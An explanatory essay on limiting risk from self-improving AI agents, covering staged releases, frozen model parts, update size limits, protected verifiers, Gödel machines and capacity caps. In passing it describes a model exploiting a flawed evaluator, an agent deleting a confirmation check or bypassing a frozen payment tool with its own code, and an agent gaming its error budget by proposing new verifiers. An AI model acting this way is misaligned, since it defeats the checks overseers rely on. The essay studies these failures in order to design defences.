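A drug trial limits harm by giving an unproven drug only to patients who enrol. In LIGHT, the weight-loss trial that ended after a leak, the drug group had only about 4,500 patients. The monitoring committee used the placebo group to help judge how many of the drug group's heart attacks, strokes and deaths would have happened without the drug.

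A committee can recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the drug a success. As with stopping for futility, this need not raise the chance of a false positive, but the trial may abandon a good drug because of bad luck. By the same reasoning, a software operator can stop a canary release after one serious failure without using up any of the error budget.

Drug trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be close to 0.1%, or about 1,000 cases among a million later users. But a new drug usually reaches those users gradually, so doctors and regulators may notice a problem before most users have taken it. A software company can send an update to a million users in an afternoon, and a flaw in the update can affect all of them before anyone reports it.

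A company can imitate a clinical trial by releasing the update in stages, but it also has to find out what happens to the users. Trial staff follow patients and record harm that the patients might not connect with the drug. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer may not notice for months, and by then the canary stage will have ended without a recorded failure.

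## Limits on which parts may change

A staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches, but somebody still has to notice the damage. A developer can prevent some kinds of damage by forbidding the changes that could cause it. This also leaves fewer combinations to test. If an agent's memory and prompts grow to a hundred items each but its tools stay fixed at ten, there are 112,000 ways to combine one item each from two or three of these parts, compared with just over a million if the tools also grew to a hundred.

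### Frozen models and lists of editable parts

Many self-improving agents keep the model's weights frozen and edit only the harness. In Xu's (2026) *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the same frozen model attempts a batch of tasks, reads the records and rewrites its own harness. The harness began as a 49-line program with a single tool for running commands. In one run, five updates by GPT-5.6 Sol expanded it to 430 lines, including code to shorten long outputs and condense the agent's history.

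Freezing the weights prevents a model from learning habits from a faulty reward, such as Composer's invalid tool calls. The agent can then change only text and code that a person can read. But it can't learn skills that a harness can't supply. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen weights with continued training on the task of placing eleven points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Performance levelled off with frozen weights but kept improving when the model continued to train.

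A developer can restrict editing further by listing the parts of the harness that may change, as Self-Harness and several similar systems do. Xu objects that a list leaves no room for mechanisms its author didn't think of. Xu's agent may therefore edit everything except the interface that calls the model, runs commands and records what happens.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measures how much such a list reduces the range of programs an agent can produce, using small logic programs instead of a language model. Each program combines eight true-or-false inputs in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one answer remains. This takes seven operations, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). An agent that may edit all seven can produce 3⁷, or 2,187, different programs. If it may edit only the four that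 read the inputs, with the other three fixed as AND, it can produce 81.

One program outside the 81 outputs "true" if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. It therefore outputs "true" when the first four are true and the last four are false. AND, OR and XOR all give "false" when both their inputs are false, so in each of the 81 programs the half that handles the last four inputs gives "false", and so does the final AND. A better search can't make the missing program reachable. When all seven operations were editable, telling the agent about an input it had got wrong cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to 10.4, but the agent could still reach only the same 2,187 programs.

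Freezing a part is attractive for safety mainly because it allows a proof like this. If a harmful behaviour requires a change to a frozen part, the developer can rule it out completely, whereas trials without failures can only put an upper limit on its rate.

But Lu's proof works only because the agent has no other way to build a program. If the agent could rewire the inputs or bypass the final AND, the proof would fail. An agent that writes and runs its own code can get around a restriction in many such ways. For example, freezing its payment tool achieves little if it can write a program that contacts the bank directly.

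### Limiting the size of an update

Xu limits how many lines of code the agent may add in each update, to 500 in the first and then 441, 300, 159 and 100. This schedule is modeled on a common practice in training neural networks, where adjustments get smaller over time. In early runs without a limit, the harness filled up with rules that held only for individual tasks, and the agent was still making large edits at the end.

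The limit rules out late rewrites, even those that would be improvements. It is also only loosely related to how much the agent's behaviour changes. Deleted lines don't count toward it, so an agent could remove the line requiring confirmation before it erases a file. A limit on how much the agent's results may change on tasks it already solves would be more relevant, but the developer can enforce that only by running tests.

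A size limit can't replace a gate either. Xu checks that an edit stays within the harness, respects the line limit and can complete a run with a simulated model, but not that it improves the score. After five updates, the harness scored about five points higher than the original on held-out tasks with GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but lower than the original with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model. Nothing in the procedure would have rejected the updates that lowered the score.

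### Keeping the verifier out of reach

The verifier most needs protection. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the test data, the statistical test and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can bypass or rewrite. This prevents an agent from passing a test by making it easier. Xu's experiments also protect the reference answers and grading tests, by adding them to the agent's environment only after the agent has finished working.

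However, a frozen verifier also preserves its mistakes. Luo and colleagues address this with two evaluators. Their system may edit a local evaluator, which provides frequent feedback for training, but not the real-world evaluator, which it uses less often and which they assume is always right.

In one test, the system had to pack circles into a square. At first, the local evaluator didn't check whether the circles overlapped or extended outside the square. The model exploited this with an arrangement that scored 35.5 on the local evaluator but zero on the real-world one. The system then added the missing checks. Later it found an arrangement with tiny overlaps that still passed, because the local evaluator tolerated overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸ while the task allowed only 10⁻¹². After a second repair, it reached a valid score of 2.636, matching the result of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system.

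The system accepts only repairs that resolve more of the recorded disagreements between the two evaluators without introducing errors in cases the local one already got right. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the local evaluator will be right about future solutions. The method also depends on an evaluator that is never wrong, which exists for geometry problems but not for most of the work people give to agents.

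### Changing only with proof

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has no frozen parts. It may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving from its axioms that

utility if it makes the change now > utility if it keeps searching

The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial software and assumptions about its environment. The right-hand side accounts for better changes that the machine might find later, so a change that passes is better than either staying the same or waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber proved this assuming the axioms are consistent.

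No rule for accepting changes is stricter than the Gödel machine's, which requires a proof that the change leads to higher utility. If the machine's axioms are true, this rule leaves no chance of error, whereas a statistical gate allows a small one. The machine can replace even its own proof-checking software, but only under the same rule. The designer still has to take the axioms on trust. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

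Such proofs are very hard to obtain for learning systems. Suppose an agent could add an instruction to create its output file early. To prove that this helps, it would need axioms describing the tasks its users will bring, and it would have to derive how billions of weights will respond to the new wording. The difficulty is getting an accurate enough model of the system and then proving anything about it. Wu and colleagues point out that uncertainty isn't the obstacle, because the axioms can include probabilities.

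The search for a proof can also take too long. Schmidhuber's method divides its time among proof techniques in proportion to their prior probability. A technique with a probability of one in a million gets a millionth of the time, so it takes about a million times as long as it would if run alone. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this search, but its guarantee requires a protected verifier.

### How growing capacity can prevent learning

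In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from data. Their answer depends on the agent's capacity, measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a family of prediction rules is the largest number of examples the family can fit however those examples are labeled.

The family of rules that flag a patient whose blood pressure is below some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. A suitable cut-off can give a single patient either label, but with two patients, no cut-off can flag the one with the higher pressure and clear the other. If the rule can instead depend on the sign of a degree-30 polynomial in blood pressure, it can switch between flagging and clearing up to 30 times as pressure rises. It can then fit any labels for 31 patients with different pressures, so the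 VC dimension is 31.

High capacity makes a good fit less informative. Suppose an agent has 1,000 labelled cases and expands its family of rules until it can fit any labels for all of them. It would then fit perfectly even if the labels were random, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it will be right about the next case.

The guarantee at stake is called distribution-free learnability. It means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever population they come from. That number grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension. If an agent can keep increasing its capacity forever, no number is enough. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if

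VC dimension of all the rules the agent can reach, taken together < ∞

The first version of the paper applied this limit to each family separately, and a later revision applies it to all of them combined. This matters because a family containing a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch to any such family can reach every possible rule. A frozen model with an editable prompt is similar, because each prompt may fix one way of answering, but the range of possible prompts is enormous.

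An agent can lose the guarantee while following its own goals. Suppose its utility function rewards fitting the data it already has and adds a small bonus for capacity, and the agent can always find an edit that raises capacity and fits the data. Each of these edits increases its utility, so it keeps making them. Few developers would reward capacity for its own sake, but an agent that accepts any edit that improves its fit to old data could also increase its capacity without limit.

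### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it passes two gates. The validation gate requires

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

and the capacity gate requires the new version to stay within a family of rules, fixed beforehand, whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation error is the share of mistakes on a separate set of n examples, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The allowance ε is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the family has a validation error more than ε away from its true error. Apart from a constant, it is

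ε ≈ √[(K + ln(1/δ))/n]

Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one. If the old version has a validation error of 20%, the new version's must be 15% or less. The old version's true error is then at least 18% and the new version's is at most 17%, so the true error has fallen by at least one point.

With high probability, this holds for every edit the rule accepts. The allowance covers every rule in the family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation examples for any number of edits. A second part of the theorem shows that, with enough training examples, the final version does nearly as well as the best rule in its own final family. The paper originally made a stronger comparison, with the best rule in the whole permitted family, but the revised paper doesn't.

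The margin also limits how many edits the agent can make. If the error starts at 30% and the best permitted rule has an error of 10%, a margin of one percentage point allows at most 20 accepted edits. To let an agent keep improving, Wang and colleagues suggest raising the capacity cap in proportion to the square root of the number of examples as data accumulate, so four times as much data would double the cap.

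### What the experiments tested

The first version of the paper included experiments on artificial data, which the revision leaves out. In one, a program learned to sort examples into two classes using polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30. It had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, and the researchers flipped 35% of the labels at random. A "destructive" rule accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen the training error, and ended with a test error of 40.9%. The two-gate rule ended at 35.0%, which is about the error a perfect classifier would have with that many wrong labels.

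This doesn't show that the capacity cap made the difference. The destructive rule also lacked a validation gate, so ordinary validation could explain the whole gap. The cap may never have blocked anything, because it was 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 has a VC dimension of 31 by the single-variable count above.

Wang and colleagues also made the validation gate looser than the theory suggests by setting the constant in the formula for ε to 0.10. With a constant of 1, the gate would have required the error to fall by more than 150 percentage points, which is impossible.

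In another experiment, the family of rules stayed fixed. One program stopped training once the sizes of its steps added up to a set total, and another continued for 50,000 steps. The program that stopped had a smaller gap between its training and test errors. This is a familiar benefit of stopping early, and the result is little evidence about agents that rewrite themselves.

### Do capacity caps work for neural networks?

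For a common type of neural network with W weights, the VC dimension is at most a constant times W log W. If that constant is 1, the bound for a network with a million weights, which is tiny by current standards, is about 14 million. Reducing ε to five percentage points would then take about 5.5 billion validation examples, and the gate would still reject any improvement smaller than ten points.

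A line limit like Xu's also caps capacity in principle, because a finite set of possible harnesses can't have an infinite VC dimension. After five updates, the harness has at most 1,549 lines. At 40 characters a line and seven bits a character, that allows about 2⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰ harnesses, ignoring the agent's notes, which the limit doesn't count. A guarantee accurate to five percentage points for all of them at once would require about 60 million tasks, while the agent's five updates used 300.

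Large networks often predict well after training on far fewer examples than these bounds require, because real data are much more regular than the worst case the theory covers. Wang and colleagues accept that this can be true of a single model, but argue that an agent that expands its capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates a risk that this regularity can't offset. That is plausible for an agent that keeps fitting the same data, but an experiment with polynomials can't show whether it happens in neural networks.

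Without a capacity cap, nobody can promise in advance that the agent will learn well from any population of examples. But a developer can still test a frozen candidate on fresh tasks, so it goes too far to suggest that no learning guarantee is possible without a cap. That test is valid whatever the candidate's capacity, and it needs only thousands of tasks. The two-gate calculation requires billions of examples because it allows unrestricted reuse of one validation set.

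A cap may still be a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking simple substitutes for capacity, such as the number of network weights, the size of a document collection or the number of functions in a tool library. An agent whose tool library grows much faster than its supply of test tasks probably deserves attention. But these counts don't provide the theorem's guarantee unless someone shows that they limit the VC dimension of everything the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues consider finding such a limit an open problem for agents that combine tools with a changing model.

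### Replacing the verifier

A developer will eventually want to change the verifier itself, perhaps because the evaluator contains a bug or the agent has started doing work that the old tests don't cover. Suppose an agent proposes an update that includes a new evaluator, and the update passes the old gate with a gain of five points. The test shows that the new version does better on the old measure, but not which future changes the new evaluator will accept. If the new evaluator approves everything, the old gate's 5% error limit no longer constrains later changes, even though the old gate worked correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument for any change to the verifier.

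Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the capacity cap, which holds only if the gate can't change or if every permitted change to the gate preserves the same cap. The second option needs something to check those changes, and that checker must either be fixed or have a checker of its own. So the agent must be unable to edit some part of the system, unless it can produce proofs as a Gödel machine does. In Luo and colleagues' system, that part is the real-world evaluator.

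In October 2026, Lu proved a limited result about agents that rewrite themselves under a fixed verifier. It assumes that:

- each candidate's code and history have a bounded length;
- one fast, fixed procedure decides which candidates may run, and others decide what they may use and check their answers;
- all candidates have the same limits on computing time;
- every admitted candidate is sound, meaning that the verifier accepts its answers only if they are correct for the same task.

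Any problem for which an admitted version could produce solutions that the verifier accepts is then still within the complexity class that the verification procedure already defined. For the simplest exact verifier, this is NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof treats the agent's code and history as part of the solution, so the verifier checks only one bounded piece of text, however many times the agent has rewritten itself.

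This doesn't make self-modification safe. Soundness is an assumption of the proof, and Lu warns that checking a candidate's syntax isn't enough to establish it. The result also doesn't cover an agent that can grow without limit, or one that changes the verifier or the rules for admitting candidates.

Lu also proves that moving a check from the harness to the final verifier doesn't change which solutions are accepted. For a self-editing agent, though, the check's location determines whether the agent can remove it. A rule against unauthorised payments is safer in a verifier the agent can't edit than in a prompt it can.

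A new verifier may also change what counts as a correct answer. Suppose two possible goals require different answers, and the agent has no information about which one its user wants. Lu shows that a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer under either goal has to reject every answer. The agent therefore needs information from outside the old rules to choose the new standard. Once it knows the goal, it may need no further help choosing.

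Researchers also amend clinical trial protocols, but a self-editing agent, unlike a drug, may write both the amendment and the argument for it. The developer has to enforce the separation between the agent and its verifier technically, for example by running the verifier on a computer that the agent can't access. A person should also approve any change, much as the FDA reviews an amended change plan.

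The remaining error budget must also carry over to the new verifier. If every change reset the budget to 5%, the agent would have a reason to keep proposing new verifiers.
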